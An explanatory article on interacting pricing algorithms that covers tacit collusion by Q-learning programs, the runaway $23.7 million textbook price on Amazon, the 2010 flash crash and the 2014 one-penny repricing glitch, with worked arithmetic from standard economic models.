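# Interacting Pricing Algorithms: Runaway Prices and Tacit Collusion

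## Pricing algorithms, competition and collusion

A pricing algorithm is software that sets or changes a seller's price without a person approving each change. Airlines and hotels have used such programs for decades, and online marketplaces have since spread them to small shops. A program used by only one seller in a market responds to customers and to slower human rivals, but when several sellers use them, the programs also respond to each other, and prices depend on how they interact. Two repricing programs once raised the price of a biology textbook to $23.7 million, which neither bookseller had intended. Economists and competition authorities worry more about a less conspicuous outcome, in which prices stay above the competitive level without anyone having agreed on them.

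### Three kinds of pricing software

Rule-based pricing tools are still far more common in e-commerce than learning ones, according to Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*. They cite a 2017 European Commission inquiry in which a majority of online firms tracked competitors' prices and two-thirds of those firms used pricing software. A program that reacts to rivals' listed prices is called a repricer. For their experiment, Hillenbrand and colleagues built a version of the dashboards on which sellers write pricing rules. The seller enters a starting price, one rule for rounds in which it holds the "Buy Box" (the slot where a marketplace displays a single offer, in this experiment the cheapest), and another for rounds in which the rival holds it. Each rule can keep the current price, set a fixed one, or add or subtract an amount from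 the seller's own price or the rival's. A final setting determines what happens if a rule would push the price past the permitted limits. Even this simplified version, with nine possible prices, allows 67,068 distinct strategies.

A learning algorithm starts without a pricing rule. Its owner supplies a list of permitted prices and something to maximize, usually profit. The program then tries prices, records what they earned and shifts toward the ones that did well. Researchers have studied Q-learning more than any other method in this setting.

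The newest systems use a large language model that sets the price by following written instructions. The common design comes from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish and two co-authors, 2024). *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes what the model receives in every round: its unit cost, a price ceiling, the market history of the last 100 rounds, an instruction to maximize long-run profit, and a note of "plans and insights" that it wrote in the previous round. The model retains nothing between calls, so the history and the note are its entire memory. Commercial products are similar but not always identical. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) mentions vendor blueprints in which a merchant agent prepares a price change for an operator to approve. Such an agent counts as a pricing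 algorithm, in the sense used here, only once the operator stops reviewing each change.

A feedback loop connects all three. Seller A's price is an input to seller B's program, and B's new price is then an input to A's. The data are easy to get. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, note that a simple query to Amazon's interface returns the current and past prices of any product. Because of the loop, nobody can determine the market price from one program alone. For example, the rule "match the rival's price" produces a price of $10 against a seller who always charges $10. Against a seller who undercuts by a cent each time, the price falls toward the floor. Two copies of the rule that start at the same price will stay there, whatever that price was.

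### Competition in a single round

Suppose two sellers offer identical goods, buyers all go to the cheaper one, and each seller sets a price once. If one seller charges more than cost, the other can take the whole market by charging a cent less, so the only stable price is at cost or one step above it. Economists call this Bertrand competition. The stable outcome is an example of a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only its own choice. The competitive price, or Nash price, is therefore the price at which no seller can gain in a single round by changing its own price while the others keep theirs.

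Real products are rarely identical, and a slightly cheaper rival rarely takes every customer. Most of the simulation literature works with a market that allows for this, which Calvano and colleagues adopted for learning algorithms and Fish carried over to language models. Each seller i offers one product at price p_i, and its sales are

q_i = exp((a − p_i)/m) / ( Σ_j exp((a − p_j)/m) + exp(a0/m) )

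This is logit demand. Here a measures the product's quality, and the term with a0 represents the outside option of buying nothing. The parameter m measures how different the products seem to buyers. As m shrinks toward zero, small price gaps move more customers, and the market approaches the identical-goods case. Potential customers total one unit, so q_i is the share who buy from seller i. That seller's profit is (p_i − c) × q_i, where c is the cost of a unit. The standard test market has two sellers with a = 2, a0 = 0, c = 1 and m = 0.25.

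To find the competitive price, consider a small price increase by one seller whose share is s. It earns a little more on each of its s customers, but it loses customers at the rate s(1 − s)/m, and each of them was worth p − c. The two effects cancel when

p − c = m / (1 − s)

When both sellers charge the same price, the solution is p = 1.473. Each seller then serves 47.1% of potential customers and earns 0.223, and about 6% of customers buy nothing.

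The monopoly price is the price that maximizes the two sellers' joint profit. When both prices rise together, customers have no reason to switch sellers, so the sellers lose sales only to the outside option. The condition becomes p − c = m / (1 − 2s), which gives p = 1.925. Each seller serves 36.5% of customers and earns 0.337, and the share who buy nothing rises to 27%. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) points out that the outside option keeps the monopoly price finite. If every customer had to buy from someone, the two sellers could raise their prices together without limit and lose no sales.

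*Market Signal Injection* (2026) gives the two prices to six decimals, as 1.472927 and 1.924981. Some papers round the latter to 1.93.

In a single round, a seller gains by undercutting the monopoly price. If its rival charges 1.925, the seller's best response (the price that earns it the most, given the rival's price) is about 1.66, which raises its share to 62% and its profit to 0.412, and leaves the rival with a profit of 0.201. If the rival then responded the same way, it would charge 1.555. The best responses after that would be 1.508 and 1.488, with later ones approaching 1.473. Two programs that took turns and always chose the price with the highest immediate profit would compete the price down within a few moves.

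### Measuring how high a price is

Because the test market has a known floor and a known joint maximum, researchers report outcomes on a scale between them. Two versions are in use:

profit index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

price index = (average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

Both measures are 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 at the monopoly outcome. Between these outcomes, the two can differ widely, as a few cases from the test market show.

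| Both sellers charge | Profit of each | Price index | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 0.223 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.70 | 0.304 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1.925 | 0.337 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.40 | 0.201 | 2.05 | −0.19 |

A price halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels already yields 71% of the profit gain between them. Profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and levels off near the monopoly price, so the last few cents of a price increase add almost nothing. A price index of 0.67 and a profit index of 0.86 can therefore describe the same market, and readers comparing figures across papers have to check which index each one uses. Calvano and colleagues report the profit index, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) report the price index for the same market in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. Bichler and colleagues use a third scale, on which 0 is unit cost and 1 is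 the highest permitted price.

The bottom row is easy to misread, as Lee (2026) warns in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. A negative profit index can mean that prices fell below the competitive level, or that they rose so far above the monopoly level that customers left. Lee therefore reports both indices.

### The same market, round after round

Sellers usually compete over repeated rounds, so a price cut today can affect what the rival charges tomorrow. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of a profit of 1 in the next round. It reflects interest and the chance that there will be no next round.

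In 1971, James Friedman described the simplest way for sellers to sustain a high price. Each seller charges the monopoly price as long as everyone has done so, and if anyone charges a different price, all of them charge the competitive price forever after. The threat is credible because when the others charge the competitive price, no seller can earn more by charging something else.

In the test market, a seller who stays at 1.925 earns 0.337 in every round, worth 0.337/(1 − δ) in total. A seller who undercuts earns 0.412 once and 0.223 in every later round, worth 0.412 + 0.223 × δ/(1 − δ). Staying is at least as good when

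δ ≥ (0.412 − 0.337) / (0.412 − 0.223) ≈ 0.39

(The unrounded profits give 0.393.) At δ = 0.95, the value Calvano and colleagues use, loyalty is worth 6.75 and undercutting is worth 4.65. At δ = 0.2, undercutting is worth more, at 0.47 compared with 0.42 for loyalty.

The punishment doesn't have to be permanent to deter a price cut. At δ = 0.95, a cut gains a seller 0.074 immediately, but a single round at competitive prices before both sellers return to 1.925 costs that seller 0.109. One round of punishment is enough for any δ above roughly 0.65.

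More sellers make the scheme harder to sustain. With four sellers and the other parameters unchanged, Lee computes a competitive price of 1.33, which earns each seller 0.08, and a monopoly price of 2.05, which earns each seller 0.20. A seller that undercuts three rivals charging the monopoly price can earn at most about 0.355, and the critical discount factor rises from 0.39 to about 0.56.

Software can easily meet all of these thresholds. At 10% annual interest, a program that reprices daily has a discount factor of about 0.9997 per round. If patience were the only requirement, sellers could sustain high prices almost everywhere.

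Theory identifies outcomes that sellers can sustain, but it does not predict which of them a particular pair of programs will reach. The scheme above sustains 1.925, similar schemes sustain many prices between 1.473 and 1.925, and charging 1.473 in every round is also an equilibrium. Bichler and colleagues aptly call this a theory of existence and not of selection. Researchers use simulations to try to predict which outcome the programs will reach.

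Fixed rules remove a classical obstacle to collusion. If both sellers know which round is the last, neither can be punished later for undercutting in it, so both charge the competitive price. Since they will do so whatever happens earlier, undercutting in the round before goes unpunished too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A person can reason this way, but a rule that applies identically in every round cannot treat the last one differently. Hillenbrand and colleagues show that in their 50-round game, when sellers must commit to such rules in advance, constant play of any price on the list, from the lowest to the highest, can be an equilibrium.

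### High prices, tacit collusion and explicit collusion

Suppose both sellers in the test market charge 1.70 round after round. This price is supracompetitive, meaning above the competitive price, and it could have arisen in at least three different ways.

The managers may have talked and settled on 1.70. This is explicit collusion, in which sellers fix prices by communicating and agreeing.

The sellers may also never have spoken, and each program may hold its price at 1.70 because the other would respond to a cut with a cut of its own. This is tacit collusion, which *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) describes as the ability of a few sellers to coordinate on higher prices or profits without an explicit agreement. A reward-punishment scheme keeps the price up. Under this strategy, a seller keeps its price high while its rivals do and cuts it after a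 deviation, which makes deviating unprofitable. Friedman's strategy is the harshest textbook example.

Or the software may be making a mistake. Calvano and colleagues mention revenue-management programs that leave competitors out when they estimate demand and so underestimate how sensitive customers are to price. In an extreme case, the two sellers' prices have always moved together in the data, so the only sales lost when prices rise are to customers who stop buying altogether. A program that ignores the rival will then solve the monopoly condition, p − c = m / (1 − 2s), while its owner believes it is competing. The price ends up at 1.925 without either seller threatening the other.

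Price alone cannot distinguish these cases, but the profit from deviating can distinguish the last two, at least in principle. If a rival is stuck at 1.70 by mistake, a seller who cuts its price to 1.57 raises its profit from 0.304 to 0.321 and keeps the gain until the rival reacts. If the rival has a working punishment scheme, the same cut loses money over time. Calvano and colleagues therefore hold that high prices are not in themselves proof of collusion, and they use the word only for prices supported by a reward-punishment scheme. They argue that the distinction also matters in practice, because firms would soon discard software that misses obvious profits, so high prices that result from errors should be short-lived. That is plausible, but it assumes that somebody notices the errors. A firm whose software errs together with its rival's sees healthy profits and has little reason to investigate.

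Researchers use "collusion" more loosely than these definitions, and papers with the word in their titles often measure only prices. Bichler and colleagues avoid it because of its legal connotations. Liability under competition law mostly depends on finding an agreement. Harrington (2018) argues in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* that collusion by programs that choose their own pricing rules does not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American prohibition. In Harrington's account, courts came to rely on communication because they could not otherwise learn what strategy a manager was following. A program's strategy, however, is written in its code.

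### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning program stores what it has learned in a table. Each row is a state, which in the standard test market is the pair of prices charged in the last round. Each column is a price the program could charge now. With 15 permitted prices, spread evenly from 1.43 to 1.97, there are 15 × 15 = 225 states and 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells. The entry Q(s, p) is the program's running estimate of its total discounted earnings if it charges p in state s and chooses as well as it can afterwards.

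After each round the program revises the one cell it has just used:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [ π + δ × max Q(s′, p′) ]

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is the largest entry in that state's row. The bracketed term estimates the value of the choice by adding the immediate profit to the discounted value of the new state. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves toward this new one.

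Let α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, and suppose both sellers charged 1.925 in the last round. For scale, 1.925 forever is worth 6.75 and the competitive price forever 4.46. Say the table currently holds 5.55 for staying at 1.925 and 5.60 for cutting to 1.66, so the program cuts. It earns 0.412, the highest one-round profit available. But the best entry in the row for the new state is only 4.90, because in earlier visits to that state the rival tended to answer with low prices. The update is

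0.85 × 5.60 + 0.15 × (0.412 + 0.95 × 4.90) = 4.76 + 0.76 = 5.52

The program's table now has a lower value for cutting the price than for holding it, so the program will hold its price the next time this state occurs. It has no concept of a rival or of retaliation, but it behaves as if it had been deterred because a lower value in one row of the table has reduced a value in another.

Q-learning needs exploration, which means trying actions that do not currently look best in order to learn their payoffs. A program that always picked the highest entry in its table would never learn about the others. Usually, the program picks a random price with some probability and the best-looking one otherwise, and the probability of a random pick shrinks over the rounds. Learning is slow because each round changes only one cell and every cell needs many visits.

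With enough exploration, Q-learning provably converges to the best possible policy for a single learner in an environment that does not change. Two learners in one market violate the assumption of an unchanging environment. The 4.90 in the example reflects how the rival used to react, but the rival is revising its own table in the meantime, partly in response to these price cuts. Calvano and colleagues state that no general result guarantees that two such programs settle down, or that they reach an equilibrium if they do. Researchers can only run the market and check afterwards. They switch learning off, so each program's policy becomes a fixed rule that maps last round's prices to a new price, and then compute whether each policy is a best response to the other.

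## The $23.7 million textbook and other price spirals

In April 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley tried to buy an extra copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992. Amazon listed 15 used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones. The seller profnath was asking $1,730,045.91 for one new copy, and bordeebook was asking about $2,198,177 for the other.

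Eisen (2011) writes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that he first took this for a graduate student's joke. When he reloaded the page the next day, both prices had risen to nearly $2.8 million and were less than $5,000 apart. By the end of that day bordeebook had raised its price again, to $3,536,675.57, which was 1.270589 times profnath's price, the same ratio as on the first day. Eisen kept watching and found that once a day profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and several hours later bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. This went on for another week, and the price peaked on April 18 at $23,698,655.93. On April 19 profnath dropped its price to $106.23, and bordeebook soon followed to $134.97, still 1.27059 times as much.

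### How two modest rules reach $23.7 million

In one full round, each seller changes its price once. If bordeebook starts the round at some price, profnath goes to 0.9983 times that price, and bordeebook then goes to 1.270589 times the result:

new price = 1.270589 × 0.9983 × old price ≈ 1.2684 × old price

Every round therefore adds about 27%, and the price doubles about every three rounds. Starting from $2,198,177, two rounds give $3,536,674, which is within two dollars of the price Eisen saw on the second day. Eight more rounds give $23,698,690, which is $34 above the actual peak. Ten rounds of the same two multiplications thus explain the rise from $2.2 million to $23.7 million almost exactly.

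The same arithmetic can be used to estimate when the spiral began. If both sellers had used these rules from the start, the price would have taken about 51 rounds to climb from $135 to the peak. At one round a day, the climb would have begun in late February. This is an extrapolation, because nobody recorded those earlier prices, but it depends very little on the starting price. From $35.54, the price of the cheapest used copy, the climb would have taken 56 rounds.

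When two sellers each set their price at a fixed multiple of the other's, the product of the two multipliers alone determines whether prices rise or fall. If seller A uses a and seller B uses b, then after n rounds B's price is (a × b)^n times its starting value. Prices grow without limit if the product is above 1, shrink toward zero or any floor set in the software if it is below 1, and stay the same if it is exactly 1.

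| Seller A charges | Seller B charges | Product | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9983 × B's price | 1.270589 × A's price | 1.268 | Doubles about every 3 rounds |
| 1.270589 × B's price | 1.270589 × A's price | 1.614 | Doubles about every 1.4 rounds |
| 0.80 × B's price | 1.25 × A's price | 1 | Stands still, with B 25% above A |
| 0.75 × B's price | 1.270589 × A's price | 0.953 | Halves about every 14 rounds |
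| 0.99 × B's price | 0.99 × A's price | 0.980 | Halves about every 34 rounds |
| 0.9983 × B's price | 0.9983 × A's price | 0.997 | Halves about every 204 rounds |

The first and last rows both contain profnath's rule, which contributed to a runaway price against bordeebook but would have slowly lowered the price against a copy of itself. Bordeebook's rule is more dangerous because it produces a runaway price with any rival that charges more than 0.787 times bordeebook's price. A rival that undercuts by 5% or 10%, which most people would consider aggressive, is well within that range.

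The price grew so fast because each seller set its price as a percentage of the other's. Suppose they had used fixed amounts instead, with profnath always 23 cents below bordeebook and bordeebook always $28.74 above profnath. These are roughly the gaps the percentages produce at a price of $135. The price would still have risen forever, but by $28.51 a round. At one round a day, it would have taken more than 2,000 years to reach $23.7 million.

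### Each rule alone, and the effect of a cap

Both rules look normal when the rival's price is fixed. If the rival charges $100, profnath's rule sets a price of $99.83 and bordeebook's sets $127.06, and the price then stays the same. A manager who checked either program against a list of ordinary competitor prices would have found nothing wrong. Tests of a single algorithm generally have this limitation.

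The loop also depended on both programs ignoring the 15 used copies on the page. If profnath's program had undercut the cheapest copy of any kind, it would have set a price of $35.48, and bordeebook's program, marking up from that price, would have set $45.08. The used copies would have limited both prices because their sellers were not setting prices as multiples of other sellers' prices. The million-dollar prices imply that the programs followed only each other, or only new copies. A third new copy at a fixed price would also have limited both prices, provided that both programs tracked the cheapest new offer.

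Eisen remarks that neither program had a sanity check on the prices it produced. The simplest check is a maximum price, and one seller's maximum is enough to stop both prices from rising. Suppose bordeebook had set a maximum of $200 and its price started at $134.97. The first round would have raised it to $171.20. In the second, bordeebook's rule would have produced $217.15, so the software would have charged $200. Profnath would then have charged $199.66, and bordeebook's rule would have produced about $254, which the cap would again have reduced to $200.

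But with a cap, the two programs would have kept the price at about $200 for as long as they ran, only because someone had entered that number as the maximum. That is still a very high price for a book with used copies from $35.54, and a steady $200 is much harder to notice than a price in the millions.

### What Eisen saw and what he guessed

Eisen saw only the prices, but he could safely infer from them that software was setting at least bordeebook's, since no person would keep arriving at the same six-decimal ratio. His account of the sellers' motives is more speculative. He writes that profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than everyone else. Bordeebook's pricing is harder to explain, because a seller who is always 27% more expensive would seem to get no orders. Eisen considers whether some buyers pay extra for a seller with a long record of good ratings, since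 bordeebook had far more ratings than most. He prefers the explanation that bordeebook did not own the book. In that case, it had copied someone else's listing and planned to buy that copy if an order came in, so it needed a price well above profnath's.

That explanation fits the multiplier and makes commercial sense, but the other explanation would have produced the same prices, and Eisen's account includes no statement from either seller. How the spiral ended is also uncertain. Eisen supposes that somebody noticed, and the drop from an eight-digit price to $106.23 looks like human intervention.

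Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the price back up at $237.19 on April 23. The two rules cannot produce that number from a restart at $106.23, because bordeebook's next prices would have been $171.20, $217.15 and $275.45. Either a seller had changed its rule or something else was affecting the price. A few days later, according to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m*, profnath had dropped out, bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy, and a third seller was offering one in better condition for $197.67.

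No report mentions anyone buying the book at these prices. On the scales from the previous section, the price index was extremely high, but the profit was presumably zero, which is below the competitive profit. The price was supracompetitive, but not because of tacit collusion. Neither seller was avoiding a profitable price cut out of fear of the other. Either could have made money by charging $100, but their software set prices without regard to demand.

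The case shows that two pricing rules, each reasonable by itself, can produce a price that neither owner wanted. One example isn't enough to estimate how often this happens. Eisen thought it impossible that his lab had stumbled on the only upward spiral, and he was probably right, because the product of two multipliers easily exceeds 1. But he noticed this one because the price was ridiculous. He would have missed a pair of programs that stopped at twice the sensible price, and such cases matter more to customers, who may actually pay it.

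### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

A year earlier, a feedback loop between trading programs had disturbed a much larger market. These programs were not pricing algorithms in the sense used here, and the main feedback seems to have run through trading volume. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share indexes that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave their explanation in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), but the commissions themselves expressed no view on it.

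MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version of the staff's account, which centers on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take. It sold all 75,000 in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale at least as large, which the company made partly by hand and partly with programs that did consider price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

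High-frequency traders were probably among the first buyers. Their programs buy and resell in very large numbers but hold only a few thousand contracts at once. These traders had accumulated about 3,300 contracts, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them while trading nearly 140,000 in total. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders then passed the same contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, and the price fell 1.7% over roughly the same period. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

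Marron (2010), in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*, reads this as a feedback loop, in which selling raised the volume and the volume sped up the selling. A small model shows when such a loop runs away. Let B be the contracts that would trade each minute without the program, and suppose each contract it sells leads to h contracts of trading in that minute, counting the sale itself and every resale. Then

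sales next minute = 0.09 × (B + h × sales this minute)

If nobody resells, h is 1, and the program settles at a pace about 10% above 0.09 × B. If each contract changes hands five times, the pace settles 82% above 0.09 × B, and if each changes hands ten times, it settles at ten times 0.09 × B. When h is above about 11, there is no steady pace, and sales grow until something outside the loop stops them. As with the booksellers, the pace settles only if the product of the two responses, here 0.09 and h, is below 1. Selling 9% of volume is unremarkable when the volume comes from buyers who want to keep what they buy, but the rule's effect again depends on what other people's software does with its output.

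The dispute is about how much the selling program contributed. In a statement the day after the report, CME Group (2010), which operates the exchange, said that the orders were legitimate hedging, that more than half of them went through while the market was rising, and that the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes. CME Group had an interest in defending its market and its customer, but its account of the timing agrees with the staff's figures, which show that the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45.

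The program's small share of volume is weaker evidence than it looks, because fast traders inflate total volume when they pass the same contracts back and forth. The staff also counted net sales by investors other than intermediaries and arbitrageurs, which came to somewhat more than 80,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45. By that measure, the program accounted for roughly two-fifths of the selling that others had to absorb.

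In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every E-mini account for that day and the three days before. They classified accounts as intermediaries if they built up no large positions and kept returning toward their usual holdings, then compared second by second how those holdings moved with prices. This relationship changed during the crash for slower market makers but not for high-frequency traders. Together, the intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts net, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. So the fast programs apparently behaved as usual that afternoon, and that behavior became part of a crash when a large seller arrived. A 2014 version of the paper states more pointedly that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. These findings support the official account, but not fully independently, because the regulators' staff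 had drawn on an early version of the same analysis.

Others explain the crash differently. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the big seller never used orders that execute immediately against waiting buyers. If so, the seller could hardly have chased the price down. But Kirilenko and colleagues report that Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, studied the seller's trades and found that half of its orders did execute immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen propose a different cause, a breakdown in arbitrage. Arbitrageurs normally keep prices aligned between markets by buying in the cheaper one and selling in the more expensive one. If they stop, a large seller can draw only on the buyers in its own market. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence for this suggestive, and an INSEAD Knowledge article about the research adds that the first stocks to show such breakdowns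 were also the first to crash. The United States government later alleged that a single trader, Navinder Sarao, helped cause the crash by placing orders he intended to cancel.

These explanations can each be partly true. For example, a volume loop does more damage when arbitrageurs have left. The feedback explanation is plausible, and good data support parts of it, but it remains uncertain how much of the total fall it explains. The textbook case is much clearer because two multipliers account for the whole price.

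The crash also produced absurd prices, and this time people traded at them. Market makers who had to keep quoting but did not want to trade had left placeholder quotes as low as a penny and as high as $100,000. When the serious quotes disappeared, orders to buy or sell at any available price were filled at the placeholder prices. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, according to MarketWatch, and the exchanges later agreed to cancel them.

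### The one-penny listings of December 2014

Software can also produce an absurd price without any interaction between sellers. Between 7 and 8 p.m. on December 12, 2014, the prices of thousands of items on Amazon's British site dropped to as little as a penny. The sellers all used a repricer called RepricerExpress. The Guardian's *Amazon sellers hit by nightmare before Christmas as glitch cuts prices* quotes a toy seller who received 1,600 orders within the hour, some for 50 or 100 copies of the same item. The owner of a video game shop told Channel 4 News, for *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014), that the shop had shipped goods worth £10,990.78 for which customers had paid £146.59.

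Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) attributes the collapse to a "self-reinforcing loop," which would make it a downward version of the textbook's price spiral. The article names no source, and other evidence points to a fault in the vendor's own system. The vendor told customers that weekend that the problem was "an issue with our software." It also told EcommerceBytes, in *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch*, that its program had sent incorrect prices to Amazon. Prices for mattresses, headphones and batteries, which do not compete with each other, fell during the same hour. An undercutting war should also have stopped at the minimum price each seller had set. Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* notes that the software was supposed to enforce that minimum but failed to do so.

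The speed required is another reason to doubt that a loop caused the price drop. Two sellers who each undercut the other by 1% would need about 357 rounds to bring a £12.99 board game down to a penny, or one round every ten seconds for an hour. A loop also cannot explain why the minimum prices failed, but it may have played some part, since software can reprice that quickly and Channel 4 News reported three days later that the original cause was still unclear.

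The penny listings did far more known damage than the textbook, although the textbook's price was much further from sensible. A price that is too high loses sales until somebody corrects it, but one that is too low can sell a seller's entire stock at a loss. Amazon cancelled most of the orders, but sellers who stored their goods in Amazon's warehouses had little chance to stop shipments already on their way. EcommerceBytes reports that only days before the fault, Amazon's British site had announced that sellers would have to enter a minimum and a maximum price for each product from January 14, 2015. Otherwise, Amazon would apply its own rules and deactivate listings whose prices looked like errors.

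Another vendor, Informed Repricer (2018), reported a smaller incident in 2018 in which its program kept lowering the prices of offers that already held Amazon's Buy Box. A code change had left the seller's identification blank, so the program no longer recognized when its own client held the Buy Box. It apparently treated the client's offer as a rival's and repeatedly undercut it. This fault produced a downward spiral with only one seller, which ended when the price reached the client's minimum.

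## Simulated markets in which learning algorithms set prices

The booksellers' programs followed rules that people had written, but researchers had by then spent about a decade studying programs that learn their own. Around 2000, Jeffrey Kephart, Gerald Tesauro and Amy Greenwald simulated markets of software sellers, which they called pricebots. When every seller chose the price with the highest immediate profit, the sellers undercut each other until little margin was left. Then one of them jumped back to a high price and the undercutting began again. When Tesauro and Kephart tried sellers that used Q-learning, which takes later rounds into account, the price wars shrank or disappeared and profits rose.

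Waltman and Kaymak (2008) simulated sellers that used Q-learning to choose how much to produce, in a market where the price falls as total output rises. The programs produced less than the competitive amount, which raised the price, and Waltman and Kaymak called this collusion. But output fell further when the programs gave no weight to future profits or had no memory of earlier rounds. A program without memory cannot punish a rival for producing more, because it has no record of what the rival did. Calvano and colleagues point out that this result raises the suspicion that the programs had simply failed to learn the best strategy.

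### Ten million simulated markets

Calvano and colleagues designed their 2020 experiment to separate these two possibilities. They used the two-seller test market described earlier, in which each program distinguishes 225 situations. Each cell of a program's table initially holds the profit that a price would earn against a rival that always sets its prices at random.

In round t, the probability that a program chooses its price at random is

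ε = exp(−β × t)

where β sets how fast exploration fades. In the case that Calvano and colleagues examine most closely, β is 0.000004 and the learning rate α is 0.15. The probability of a random price is then 67% after 100,000 rounds, 14% after 500,000 and 2% after a million. Random choices alone update each of the 3,375 cells about 20 times on average. Fading has to be slow because each program's experiments disturb the other's learning. Even after 500,000 rounds, at least one of the two sellers is choosing at random in a quarter of all rounds.

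Theory does not determine which values of α and β a firm would choose, so Calvano and colleagues tried 100 values of each. They ran 1,000 markets for every combination, or ten million in total. They counted a market as settled once neither program's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 rounds in a row. Nearly all settled before the limit of a billion rounds, taking about 400,000 rounds when the programs explored little and several million when they explored a lot.

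The average profit index ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 across the combinations. In the case examined most closely, it was 0.85. Two sellers earn that much if both charge about 1.77, compared with a competitive price of 1.473 and a monopoly price of 1.925. In 64% of the individual markets, each seller ended on a constant price, but the two prices were the same in fewer than half of those. Another 24% alternated between two sets of prices, and the remaining 12% went through longer cycles.

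Calvano and colleagues then checked whether the two programs' frozen policies were best responses to each other. In about half of the markets they were, at least in the situations that arose. The average loss from imperfect play was only 0.2% of profit. Markets with constant prices did best on this test, while those with long price cycles almost never passed it. The programs were less reliable in situations they no longer encountered, and very few pairs would have responded optimally in all 225 possible situations.

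Other researchers have reproduced the high prices. In *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, Schildknecht (2026) translated the original code into another programming language and again found profit indices of 0.70 to 0.90. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 new pairs under a slightly different procedure and reported an average price index of 0.67, which in this market corresponds to a profit index of about 0.86.

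### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues tested what kept the sellers from undercutting each other. Once a market had settled, they forced one program to cut its price for one round, to the level that would earn it the most if the rival did not react. Both programs then went back to following their learned policies.

When both sellers in a pair settled on the same price, it was most often 1.78, the tenth price on the list. The table shows such a pair during the test. The rival's response of 1.54 is the average that Calvano and colleagues report. They say only that the forced seller then charges slightly more than its rival, so the table uses the next higher price on the list. The profits come from the demand formula.

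| Round | Forced seller's price | Rival's price | Forced seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.322 |
| 1 | 1.62 (forced) | 1.78 | 0.354 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.54 | 0.247 |
| 3 to about 7 | rising | rising | recovering |
| Afterwards | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.322 |

The seller forced to cut its price earns 0.031 more in round 1 than before the cut, but 0.075 less in round 2. The loss in that single round of the price war is more than twice the gain, and it grows while prices climb back. Across all 1,000 markets, the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and lowered discounted profit by 3–4% on average.

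Calvano and colleagues read this as a reward-punishment scheme, partly because the cut is unprofitable. They also point to round 2, when the forced seller is free to set its own price again. Its rival charged a high price in round 1, yet the seller keeps its own price low, as it would if its strategy took the punishment into account. Even if a seller cuts its price by just one step, from 1.78 to 1.74, both prices then drop much further before they recover. A simple drift back to the resting point would not obviously explain that further drop. Finally, across the combinations of α and β, deeper price cuts by the rival were correlated with higher profits (a correlation of 0.76).

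Calvano and colleagues never observed Friedman's strategy of permanent punishment, and they think this is because the programs experiment. A program that experiments will eventually cut its price by chance, and two programs that punished every cut permanently would then be stuck at low prices until further experiments led them out. Pairs that can recover from accidental cuts have an advantage during training. In 92% of the markets, the programs returned to their usual prices from all of the 225 situations.

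The pattern is well established. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test, the rival's price fell in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs, and both prices returned to normal after 4.7 rounds on average. They and several other researchers dispute that the pattern is a punishment scheme.

### More sellers, unequal costs and less patience

Calvano and colleagues then changed the market one feature at a time, keeping α and β at the values above. All figures in the table are profit indices.

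| Market | Profit index |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's unit cost is 0.50 instead of 1 | 0.76 |
| One seller's unit cost is 0.25 instead of 1 | 0.71 |
| Smaller random changes in demand | 0.80 |
| Larger random changes in demand | 0.70 |
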